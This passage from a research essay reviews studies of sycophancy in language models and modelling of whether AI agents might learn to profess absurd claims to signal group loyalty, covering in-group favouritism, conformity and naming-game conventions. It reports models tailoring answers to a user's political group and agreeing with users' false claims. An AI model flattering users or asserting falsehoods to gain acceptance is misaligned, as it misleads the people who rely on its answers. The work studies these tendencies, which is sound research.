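| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi moved away from the opinions that users stated but strongly towards the positions of the users' groups. Across the 13 models, the two kinds of susceptibility had a rank correlation of −0.76, so a test that used only stated opinions would have made some of the most easily swayed models look independent. When the prompt included both the political type and an opinion, the answers shifted by less than the sum of the separate effects.

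In a few cases the group won out over the person. When a user described as a Committed Conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right, by nearly 7 points each. Ordinary sycophancy can't easily explain that, since the models were disagreeing with the user. (The judges agreed with one another less about answers to these combined prompts, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.)

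This doesn't show that the models were trying to be accepted by conservatives. The prompt asked for an analysis for this particular user, so the models may have given a conservative analysis as the more useful answer. The positions were also ordinary policy views. In six of the models, answers for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the type furthest to the right, leaned less to the right than answers for Committed Conservatives. If the models were seeking a group's approval, one might expect the most partisan users to get the most partisan answers. In some of the answers for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the model analysed the group instead of speaking for it.

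### Models trained on one group's opinions

Models trained to share the opinions of a single group roughly correspond to the case where s is close to 1. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small models to 13 American groups, including Democrats, Republicans, and people with high and low incomes. They used three methods: a one-line description of the group in the prompt, training on preferred answers alone, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each preferred answer argued for the group's most common response to a survey question, and each rejected answer argued for a different response.

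Training on pairs worked best. On new questions where the groups disagreed, it raised the share of answers matching the model's own group from 29% to 41%, while the share matching another group fell from 29% to 28%.

The researchers then tested for side effects, using prompts that gave no sign of anyone's group. One test used 200 posts in which people asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and the community said yes. Training on Republican answers made all four base models validate the writers less, while training on Democratic answers made three of the four validate them more. The models trained on Democratic answers also abandoned fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. But which group's answers a model was trained on made no clear difference to how much its accuracy fell when a user stated a false belief.

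Training a model to please one group often made it more sycophantic on some measures and less on others, so an average over all seven would have hidden at least half of the change. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences between groups may be due to chance.

These models kept their group's outlook even when no member of the group seemed to be present, so it looks more like a sincere belief than a performance. Signals can be sincere, though, so sincerity alone doesn't count against the signalling theory. The use of survey answers as training data is a bigger limitation. The most common answer in a survey is unlikely to be absurd, and it shows what members of a group think, not what they would reward somebody else for saying. For example, a crowd at a rally may cheer for a speaker who goes much further than most of them would.

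### When the user cannot see the answer

If models agree with false claims to win approval, they should do it less when the person they are agreeing with can't see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* and found that whether that person could see the answer made little difference.

They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). They kept the questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a sentence in which the user endorsed the wrong option that another model found most plausible. Some prompts told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. Others told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never find out what it was. Both kinds of prompt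 said that the score depended only on factual correctness.

The user's false claim drew the models towards the wrong option by about the same amount in both conditions.

The models could have produced this result by ignoring the information about who was listening. To check, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and whether the user could see it. They also added a side task in which the models chose between RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. The higher-scoring choice was therefore RELAY when the user received the response and SAFE when only the grader did. In other versions, SAFE always earned more, which would reveal whether a model picked RELAY whenever a user was watching, regardless of the points. These checks showed that the models could identify who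 would see the answer and act on that information.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that the models were treating the user's claim as evidence and giving it too much weight. Several of their other results fit this explanation:

- The same false claim was more persuasive when the prompt attributed it to an expert or a textbook than when it came from the user.
- Models adopted a source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%.
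- When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer more often sided with the source.

An unsupported claim from the user was more persuasive than the same claim from a friend or a stranger, but this extra influence might have nothing to do with approval.

The researchers also studied two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to contribute most to sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched for the weights behind updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. By comparison, repeating the search for sycophancy weights with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

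This is good evidence that current models don't agree with users on factual questions simply to win the approval of whoever is watching. The implications for models trained on approval are less clear, because the experiment varied who would see the answer, not who had rewarded the model in the past. A model that learned to agree because raters liked agreement could keep agreeing after the raters are gone, just as the applicant in the earlier example could learn to praise the team's software without knowing why. The prompts also specified that only correctness counted, so a model had nothing to gain by pleasing the user even when the user was watching.

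The researchers also tested a different kind of claim from the ones that matter here. They used plausible wrong answers to exam questions, which don't mark anyone as a member of a group. Overweighting evidence less naturally explains why a model would endorse a claim it can recognize as absurd. They also didn't test a model trained to win the approval of one political side. They found no consistent evidence that the mechanism behind factual sycophancy also produces social sycophancy, such as excessive validation of a user's moral views, so a model might handle questions of loyalty differently from questions of fact.

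### From agreement to affiliation signal

Even a model that learned to please one side would not necessarily say anything absurd, because it could usually please the same people with a plausible claim. For example, it could say that the losing candidate had the better economic policy, instead of claiming that the candidate is secretly president. Training would favour the absurd claim only if the raters liked it more than the plausible one.

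The size of the difference depends on the audience. Suppose the plausible claim gains 1 point from each supporter and loses 0.2 points with each opponent, while the absurd claim loses 1 point with each opponent.

| Share of supporters (s) | Average reward for the plausible claim | What each supporter must give the absurd claim for it to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | More than 2.87 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | More than 1.04 |

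For the absurd claim to win in the mixed pool, supporters would have to like it almost three times as much as the plausible one. In the personalised case, a preference of about 4% is enough. If supporters like the two equally, the plausible claim wins in both cases. None of these studies compared an absurd claim with a plausible claim for the same side, so they don't show whether raters have even the 4% preference.

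Supporters might prefer the absurd claim if they took it as proof that the model was on their side, but personalisation makes it very weak proof. A model that makes the claim only to supporters loses no approval from opponents, and it may later tell them the opposite. Supporters who understood this would learn nothing about the model's loyalty from the claim. They might still enjoy it, and their ratings would then train the model to repeat it, but that would be flattery rather than an affiliation signal. People who rate a chatbot also have little reason to care whether it is loyal, whereas an agent about to share its budget with a partner could lose a good deal if the partner is disloyal.

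## Training among agents that choose their partners

If developers train agents in a market where agents pick their own partners, professing an absurd position could help an agent get picked. Whether it does depends on how many partners ask for it.

### When the claim spreads

Suppose each applicant meets one team at random. A share q of the teams accept only applicants that say the software has never failed, and the other teams accept anyone. Membership is worth b, and the claim costs the applicant c. An applicant that makes the claim always gets in, and earns b − c. A silent applicant gets in only at the undemanding teams, and earns (1 − q)b on average. Making the claim is better when

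b − c > (1 − q)b, or more simply, q > c/b

For the committed applicant in the earlier example, membership is worth 10 and the claim costs 4, so the threshold is 0.4.

| Share of teams that demand the claim (q) | Average reward for making it | Average reward for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 |

An opportunist, which would lose 5 overall by making the claim, does better to stay silent even when every team demands it.

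If the other teams turn away anyone who makes the claim, an agent that makes it gains some partners but loses others. The threshold then rises, and making the claim benefits the agent only when q is above (1 + c/b)/2, which is 0.7 with these numbers.

The share q can also change during training. Suppose agents that got in by making the claim then demand it from the next applicants. This makes the threshold of 0.4 a tipping point. When q is below it, applicants learn to stay silent and the custom dies out, but when q is above it, they learn to make the claim and each new member adds to the demand.

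### Getting started

When no team demands the claim, an agent that makes it loses 4 and gains nothing. A team that demands the claim before any agent makes it will get no recruits. A market without the custom will therefore tend to stay without it, even if the custom would work well once established.

The practice could start by chance in a small market. If each team independently has a 10% probability of treating the claim as a sign of loyalty, the probability that more than 40% of teams do so is about 1 in 120 with five teams, about 1 in 600 with ten, and practically zero with a hundred.

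But teams that run on the same model are not independent. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of loyalty oaths, creeds and people who prove their loyalty by defending the indefensible. If a model has learned to associate absurd claims with loyalty, every team that runs on it may favour such claims from the start. Most agents run on three families of models, so a single learned association could put q above 0.4 immediately. But developers also train models to be honest, so a team might instead reject an applicant for an obvious falsehood. Nobody seems to have measured which tendency is stronger.

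Copying can also help agents settle on the same position. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing, but most models tended to adopt the more popular option, and small leads could grow until everyone agreed. Llama 3 70B agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested.

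Copying of this kind makes a common claim more common, but it won't help a claim that hardly any agents make. Agents in the experiment also lost nothing by choosing any of the options. An agent that copies a choice with no penalty might not copy one that loses it four clients.

### Claims that the model never tries

As with training on human approval, the claim might never appear in the samples used for training. If the model makes the claim once in 10,000 applications, there is a 10% chance that it will appear at least once in 1,000 applications and a 63% chance in 10,000. A model trained to be truthful may make it much less often.

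A few tries may not be enough for training to favor the claim, either. If half of the teams demand the claim, making it earns 6 every time, while silence earns 10 half of the time and 0 the other half. The claim is better by only one point on average, which is small compared with the ten-point variation in the reward for silence.

Developers often encourage variety for other reasons. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), small neural networks learn whom to play against, and their reward includes a bonus for varied choices, weighted at 0.01. A bonus like this makes rare actions more frequent, but a language model can write so many different sentences that a little extra variety is unlikely to produce one particular falsehood about the software.

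A model could more plausibly reach the absurd claim in small steps than all at once. An applicant might say that the software rarely fails, which is only slightly generous. If teams prefer this to the plain failure rate, training makes it common, and some applicants will then write "almost never", and later "never". But this only works if teams reward mild exaggeration, which is poor evidence of loyalty because an applicant loses little by it. At first, teams would have to reward it for some other reason, such as liking praise.

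An applicant that can read successful applications can see that they all contain the same odd sentence and copy it, so it doesn't need to come up with the sentence by chance. Training can then reinforce a claim that the model first copied from its prompt.

### Arbitrary words in groups of language models

Groups of language models can settle on an arbitrary word without any training. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, showed this with a naming game that repeatedly paired two agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent picked a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The points were only text in the prompt, which also listed the agent's last five encounters. The models' weights never changed, and no agent knew that it belonged to a group.

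With each of the four models tested, all the agents in a group settled on the same letter, and with three of the four they did so within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. In a version with two letters, agents almost always repeated a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure.

Ashery and colleagues then added stubborn agents that always used a letter other than the one the group had settled on. The share of stubborn agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the agreed letter. In some groups of Llama 3.1 agents, the model's bias against the agreed letter was so strong that the group abandoned it without any stubborn agents. A small faction might therefore be able to change a group's custom, but the size required is hard to predict.

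These letters are conventions and can hardly be called membership signals. There are no outsiders for a letter to exclude, and agents can't refuse a partner. Once a letter is popular, using it is also in every agent's interest, whereas an agent that could make an absurd claim can instead say nothing, without penalty.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used a similar two-word game to study the effect of group size. Running thousands of language models would have been too expensive, so they recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five encounters, and simulated agents with those probabilities. This again left the weights fixed. They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many of them socially loaded. The table shows how often groups of simulated GPT-4o agents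 settled on "African" when they had to choose between "White" and "African".

| Number of agents | Share of groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In small groups, early luck can decide which word a group settles on. In large groups the luck averages out, and the result depends on how the model reacts to its encounters. A group doesn't always settle on the word that a single agent prefers. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The result can also differ between models. Qwen groups and Phi groups settled on "her" over "his", while GPT groups and Llama groups did the opposite.

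Markers are useful only if different groups have different ones. Two large groups that run on the same model would tend to settle on the same word, so the word couldn't be used to tell them apart. Two small groups might settle on different words by chance. Two large groups on different models might differ reliably, but then the word would mainly show which model each group runs on. Flint and colleagues studied groups in which every agent ran on the same model, so it isn't clear what mixed groups would do.

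### Simulated status symbols

A simulation from Google DeepMind comes closer to signalling, because the agents had an audience. In *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents the personalities of invented people in Los Angeles. All ran on the model Gemma-3-27B. For five simulated days, the agents bought food, gadgets, clothes and accessories in a market. In the social version, they also went on a first date after each day's shopping. They saw one item their date was wearing, then talked for 80 turns. Their memories of the dates went into later prompts, but their weights stayed the same. The researchers ran each version ten times.

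| Version | Luxury goods as a share of purchases | Luxury goods as a share of bids |
|---|---|---|
| Real brands, no dates | 21% | 12% |
| Real brands, dates | 35% | 31% |
| Real brands, dates, prices held fixed | 48% | 45% |
| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, dates | 29% | 33% |

The invented brands, such as the "Serrurier Juliette Handbag", can't have appeared in the model's training data, so the model wasn't just repeating their reputation. But their descriptions and prices were like those of the real luxury goods, and a model could easily infer that a Serrurier Juliette Handbag is meant to impress, so an arbitrary object would be a harder test.

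Cross and colleagues conclude from the version with fixed prices that social contagion, rather than the cost of the signal, drove the demand. The result rules out rising prices as the reason agents wanted the goods. But the researchers fixed each price at its starting level, so a Chanel handbag was still much more expensive than a taco. The agents could have valued luxury goods partly because they were expensive, and bought more of them because they stayed affordable.

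The researchers also tested choices unrelated to shopping. Agents shared a video expressing moral outrage in 42% of cases when they had a social life, compared with 29% when they didn't. This is the closest of these results to an affiliation signal, because sharing could win likes from political allies and lose friends who disagreed. In another version, agents picked a colour for their social media banner, whose only possible benefit was that others with the same colour might be friendlier. The Los Angeles agents chose green more often and violet less often when they had dates. Agents with personalities from Kerala in India chose green more than 70% of the time without dates, and even more often with them.

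However, the researchers wrote most of the social rewards into the scenarios and decided who dated whom, so an agent that wore the wrong watch didn't lose a partner. Before acting, each agent also had to consider what a person like it would do in that situation, which invites role-playing and imitation. The results show that language models readily adopt displays they have seen others make, which is one way a marker could start, but not that agents would keep a display because it gets them accepted.

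### How the reward is set up

Training could turn a copied marker into a signal, but only if the marker raises the reward of the agent that uses it.

Suppose developers reward each of ten agents with the average of what all ten earn. If the absurd claim gets one agent into a team instead of another, the swap doesn't change the average, but the four lost jobs lower everyone's reward by 0.4. Training should therefore discourage the claim, although slowly, because only a tenth of the loss shows up in the speaker's own reward. This kind of training doesn't necessarily remove habits the model already had. The agents that formed factions by model-family label, for instance, did so even though the whole group succeeded or failed together.

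If each agent keeps what it earns and can choose its partners, an agent can gain 6 points by making the same claim to a team that would otherwise have rejected it. Experiments with small neural networks show that partner choice can determine whether agents learn to cooperate. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma, and training changed their networks' weights. Agents that met at random quickly learned to defect and never stopped. Agents that could choose whom to play learned to cooperate most of the time after about 15,000 episodes. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) explains that these agents learned to prefer partners with a history of cooperating, which made a good reputation valuable.

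Cooperating in one of these games requires an agent to give something up, as professing an absurd position does. The agents learned to cooperate anyway because it got them chosen as partners. But they chose partners by their past actions, which are directly useful to know. For an absurd claim to get an agent chosen, other agents would have to find that it helps them predict behaviour they can't see in the record.

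No published study seems to have trained the weights of language models in a setting where they choose their partners. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), two teams of three agents played a tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players could end a match and move on to another opponent, but they didn't choose their teams, and their weights stayed fixed. Language models may not learn what the small networks learned. Models cooperated much less when Tewolde and colleagues showed them their partners' histories than when they played the same partner repeatedly. They even cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the last round than with players who had no history yet. These models weren't trained on the games, though, and training might well correct this.

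Agents could also select one another through ratings. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to learn both how to rate others and how to treat them given their ratings. Nobody told the agents what deserves a good rating, and they developed shared standards and cooperation at the same time. In principle, such standards could come to include saying the right words. But the agents learned to rate from the rewards they earned in the game, so giving bad partners good ratings would tend to reduce those rewards.

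That safeguard disappears if developers use the ratings themselves as the reward. An agent's reward then depends on what other agents think of it, and a rater loses nothing by approving of nonsense. As with human approval, the share of sympathetic raters determines whether making the claim increases the agent's reward.

A pointless demand can also survive training for a reason unrelated to proving loyalty. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to gather berries, some of them poisonous. The poison took effect only later, so the agents had trouble learning which berries to avoid. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo and others punished them for it. When a harmless berry was also taboo, agents learned faster and more reliably to obey taboos and punish offenders, and they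 were better off in the middle stages of training. Perhaps the second taboo gave them more practice at enforcing rules. A team of agents might similarly benefit from punishing members that admit the software fails, even if the claim didn't help the team predict who would stay.

### Secret handshakes and green beards

A marker that takes no sacrifice to display can get started much more easily, since its threshold is c/b = 0. The economist Arthur Robson's 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games* describes a population stuck in a bad habit, such as driving on an inconvenient side of the road because everyone else does. A few mutants have a marker of this kind and can recognise it in one another. They keep to the old habit with ordinary members of the population, which loses them nothing, and gain by using a better one among themselves, so they spread. This kind of marker is now usually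 called a secret handshake.

The biologist William Hamilton had earlier imagined a gene that gives its carrier a visible mark, lets the carrier recognise the mark in others, and makes the carrier help them. Richard Dawkins used a green beard as the example of the mark, which gave the idea its name. The arrangement is safe from cheats as long as one gene has all three effects. If a mutant grows the beard but doesn't help others, it still receives help, so it spreads.

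Something similar to a green beard could arise if developers train one model to play both the applicants and the teams. Because the same weights would write and judge the applications, one change in training could make the model more inclined both to use a phrase and to favour it. Neither applicants nor teams would then have to wait for the other to change first.

But the third part, actually being loyal, is only loosely tied to the first two. *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) gives the example of a social amoeba in which the same stickiness identifies a cell and makes it cooperate, so a cell can't show the sign without cooperating. A language model has no equivalent, so its operator can instruct it to leave once the budget is spent, and it will still write the phrase perfectly.

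### How mimics invade

A handshake that doesn't lower its user's payoff fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma for this reason. Robson found that it could improve outcomes only temporarily. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, worked out what happens next, using a handshake that may lower its user's payoff. Mutants that know the handshake cooperate with one another and take over a population of defectors. Then other mutants copy the handshake, defect against everyone, and take over. Eventually a group appears with a new handshake, and the cycle starts again. When mutations are extremely rare, cooperation prevails half of the time on average.

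How well cooperators do depends on how easily they can escape. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, each individual has one of K coloured tags and meets only others with the same tag. In one simulated population of 50, cooperators with red tags lasted about 1,200 steps before red defectors appeared and ruined them. Blue cooperators emerged at around step 4,500, and blue defectors found them at around step 6,000. If every combination of tag and behaviour is equally likely to arise by mutation, cooperators are more common than defectors over time when

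benefit of help to the receiver / cost to the helper > (K + 1)/(K − 1)

Help must be worth more than three times what the helper gives up when there are 2 tags, but 1.02 times is enough when there are 100. The threshold falls because, with K tags, a defector can become a cooperator under any of the K − 1 others, which no defectors use yet.

A team could use any of countless sentences as a tag, which seems to favour cooperators if behaviour and tag usually change together, as the formula assumes. If individuals change only their behaviour at rate u and change both at rate v, the ratio of the recipient's gain to the helper's loss must exceed 1 + 2u/v. When u is ten times v, that ratio must exceed 21. Among AI agents, u may be large, because one line of instructions can turn a loyal agent into an opportunist that keeps the team's phrase.

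### A new marker or a costlier one

A team that finds mimics using its phrase can switch to another phrase or demand a costlier signal. In the runaway model described earlier, outrage drives members to ever costlier signals. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found constant switching between signals instead. They simulated 1,800 agents that met in random pairs. Each agent sent one of 100 signals and decided whether to cooperate based on the signal it received. Each signal had a fixed cost between 0 and 0.5, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperators got 3 each and a defector could get 5 from a cooperator. More successful agents had more offspring, which inherited their signals and responses with occasional changes.

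Costly signals and some cooperation spread, although defecting remained more common. But how common a signal became depended mainly on its net payoff, the cooperation it attracted minus its cost. When a signal became popular, it attracted defectors, cooperators stopped responding to it, and the population switched to another. In a game where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, the agents had no reason to exploit one another, and they settled on a few low-cost signals.

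This is some evidence against the idea that mimics push groups towards more and more burdensome markers. It isn't a fair test for absurd claims, though, because a given signal reduced every agent's payoff by the same amount. A larger reduction couldn't keep defectors out, so there was no selection pressure for burdensome signals over new ones. Abolhasani and colleagues think their account suits badges and styles whose meaning comes from convention, and that the older theory of honest signals remains plausible where people use displays to choose long-term partners. A team choosing a member to share its budget with is closer to choosing a long-term partner.

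Switching to a new phrase also doesn't help much with recruiting. An honest newcomer won't know a secret phrase, and opportunists can copy a public one. In the evolutionary models, cooperators get a head start because mimics have to wait for a chance mutation, but language models can copy a phrase as soon as they see it.

A marker with a larger penalty can keep out mimics that copy it instantly, provided the penalty is larger for them than for committed applicants. The table gives the threshold c/b for several situations. If the threshold is above 1, the claim is never worth making.

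| Situation | Value of membership (b) | Cost to a committed applicant | Cost to an opportunist | Threshold for the committed | Threshold for opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free greeting | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The claim that the software has never failed | 10 | 4 | 15 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| The same claim, when a new account costs 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| The same claim, when the team has become more attractive | 20 | 4 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
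| A wilder claim that loses twice as many jobs | 20 | 8 | 30 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

In the third and fourth rows, the claim works for a while but stops working once too many teams demand it. With cheap accounts, only committed applicants make the claim when between 40% and 60% of teams demand it. Above 60%, opportunists find it worth making too, so it no longer shows who is committed. A team that adopted the custom early might get loyal members, but one that adopted it late would get opportunists as well.

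The wilder claim in the last row keeps opportunists out again, but it is harder to introduce than the old claim because 40% of teams must demand it instead of 20%. It also works only if new accounts are expensive. If a new account costs 6, neither kind of applicant can lose more than 6, so making the claim wilder only removes the difference between their losses.

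## What present agents do with group labels, peers and badges

A custom of professing absurd positions would probably start more easily among agents that already favour their own group. Researchers have reported in many experiments that language-model agents do this even when the groups are meaningless. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen found that much of the favouritism disappears when the agent has to give something up for it, and that most of what remains is copying.

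Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between another member of its own group and a member of the other group. A log recorded who gave what to whom, and which group everyone belonged to. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions about another ten points. In one version it had to give all the points away, and in the other it could keep some or all of them. Chen ran this with fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests with three Claude models.

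Favouritism here means the points an agent gives a member of its own group minus the points it gives an outsider. The label effect is how much favouritism rises when an agent sees the group names but not the log. The history effect is how much further it rises when the agent also sees the log.

| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
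| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When GPT-4.1 mini could not keep points for itself, the group names alone made it give its own side 6.23 points more than the other side. When it could keep points, the difference fell to 1.84. The difference fell similarly in all twelve OpenAI models that showed a large label effect when they could not keep points. Removing the sentence "you receive nothing either way" from the prompt cut the share of agents that gave all ten points to one side from over half to a quarter, and adding the option to keep points cut it to zero.

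Chen suggests that a choice invites the model to act out its group membership when favouring the group requires no sacrifice. Such favouritism resembles cheap talk, since an agent that favours its group only when it gives up nothing by doing so has shown little loyalty. Chen also points out that every earlier experiment on language models with arbitrary groups and one-off decisions seems to have used a choice of this kind.

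The history effect is larger in the costly version, but for the weaker models it depends on the wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10. The effect persisted under every wording for nine of the stronger models.

### Copying what the group does

To find out what agents learn from the log, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones and hid the group names during the decision. The table shows favouritism in the costly version. In the invented logs for the last column, both groups favour their own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group has been stingy towards the agent and the outsider generous.

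| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Agents copied what they had seen their group do. Agents from all eighteen models favoured the other group when their own group had done so. Attachment to the group can't easily explain this, so Chen interprets the results as conformity rather than identity. GPT-6 Astra had looked impartial in the first experiment only because its agents split the points evenly in the first round, saw an even split in the log, and kept doing the same. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied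 favouritism towards its own, so something in its training may limit which norms it follows.

The last column shows what happens when an individual's record conflicts with the group's habits. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider.

These agents shared points rather than made claims, but an agent that reads a log full of members praising the software might start praising it too. The stronger models relied on individual records, which also supports the earlier point that a team has less need of an applicant's praise when it can look up the applicant's past.

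### Paying to show a badge

Chen also ran the closest published test of whether agents will give up points to signal membership. Chen wrote several alternative continuations of the ten-round log, in which a member of the agent's group won a tournament, became very rich, lost everything or was caught cheating. The agent could then spend one point to display its group's badge or to publicly disavow the member.

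The models differed a lot. No GPT-6 Astra agents normally paid for the badge, but 79% did after a member's success. Among GPT-5.4 agents, 98% normally paid for it, but only 48% did after a member of their own group was caught cheating. With fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models, 96 to 100% of agents paid to disavow the cheat. In a reduced version of the test, every Claude Haiku 4.5 agent paid to do so, but only 12% of Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents and no Claude Opus 5.5 agents did.

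Displaying a badge differs from professing an absurd claim because a Gold agent that displays a Gold badge is telling the truth, and outsiders have no reason to think it foolish or dishonest. Every agent gives up one point to display the badge, so the display can separate loyal members from disloyal ones only if loyal members value it more. Chen also wrote the later rounds in advance, so other members couldn't treat an agent better for wearing the badge. The display therefore fails the first condition for an affiliation signal, at least within the experiment.

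GPT-6 Astra agents paid for the badge when their group looked good, much as people are proud when a member of their group succeeds. An agent would show more commitment by keeping the badge after a scandal, but about half of the GPT-5.4 agents stopped paying for it then.

Agents partly followed their group's lead on the cheat. When the group excused it, the share of agents that paid to disavow it fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3, which looks like conformity. But GPT-4.1's share also fell, from 100% to 67%, when the group publicly condemned the cheat. Copying the group or trying to please it would not obviously cause that drop. Chen's explanation is that the group had already condemned the cheat on the agents' behalf.

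What the agents said and displayed did not reliably predict how they treated their group. A scandal made them less proud of the group, but on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models it changed what they gave uninvolved members by less than one point. In another test, a rival group spent five rounds excluding, blaming and robbing the agent's group. No GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would change groups, but all of them gave up three of their ten points to leave when Chen offered them the chance, mostly for a neutral third group. The agents made these statements in a questionnaire, however, and not to other members of the group.

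### Whose answers agents believe

An agent that shares points with its group might still refuse to repeat the group's mistakes. Lei and colleagues tested this by giving a model a persona, such as a software engineer, and having it answer a multiple-choice question alone. The model then saw the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar one, and answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers on difficult exam questions when the two peers differed most in their similarity to the agent.

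| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 58.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5 | 60.2 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1 | 49.8 | 86.1 |

GPT-4o benefited much more from a correct answer when it came from the similar peer, and DeepSeek-V3 ignored the dissimilar peer almost completely. Similarity mattered less when only one peer spoke. GPT-4o then adopted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time from a similar peer and 30.8% from a dissimilar one. So these models readily adopt answers from any peer, and similarity mainly affects which peer they follow when peers disagree.

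These results could still mean that agents treat similar peers as better informed. In one example prompt, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist. The bias was also stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, as one would expect if the model used similarity as a clue when it was unsure. Lei and colleagues think the bias is more than a way of handling uncertainty, because it also appeared on questions with no definite right answer. But a model can be unsure about those questions too.

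Lei and colleagues tried three prompt changes on GPT-4o, and all of them reduced the bias. The most effective told the agent to judge each answer on its factual correctness and ignore any shared background. The second most effective made the agent list reasons each answer might be wrong, then reasons each might be right, before deciding. The least effective had the agent imagine what a logician and a sceptic would say.

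Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, used groups that carry less information about competence. They showed twelve open models seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Labels identified the peers by arbitrary colour group, by model family, or as AI rather than human. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model gave up its own answer for the peers' wrong one, averaged over the three kinds of label.

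| Peers | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Own group | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| Other group | 7.6 | 5.6 |

In a classic experiment with people, the corresponding figures were 32% with no group labels, 58% for the person's own group and 8% for the other group. The models' bias towards their own group was much smaller, and when they reasoned before answering, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant on average. The bias against outsiders was strongest when the groups were arbitrary colours. Models that answered without reasoning first then adopted the other colour's wrong answer only 4.2% of the time.

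Models that answered directly were more likely to repeat their own group's wrong answer when an outsider corrected it. Their conformity rose to 21.4% when a single member of the other group gave the correct answer. This effect also disappeared when the models reasoned first, so it may matter little for the strongest current agents, which normally reason before they act.

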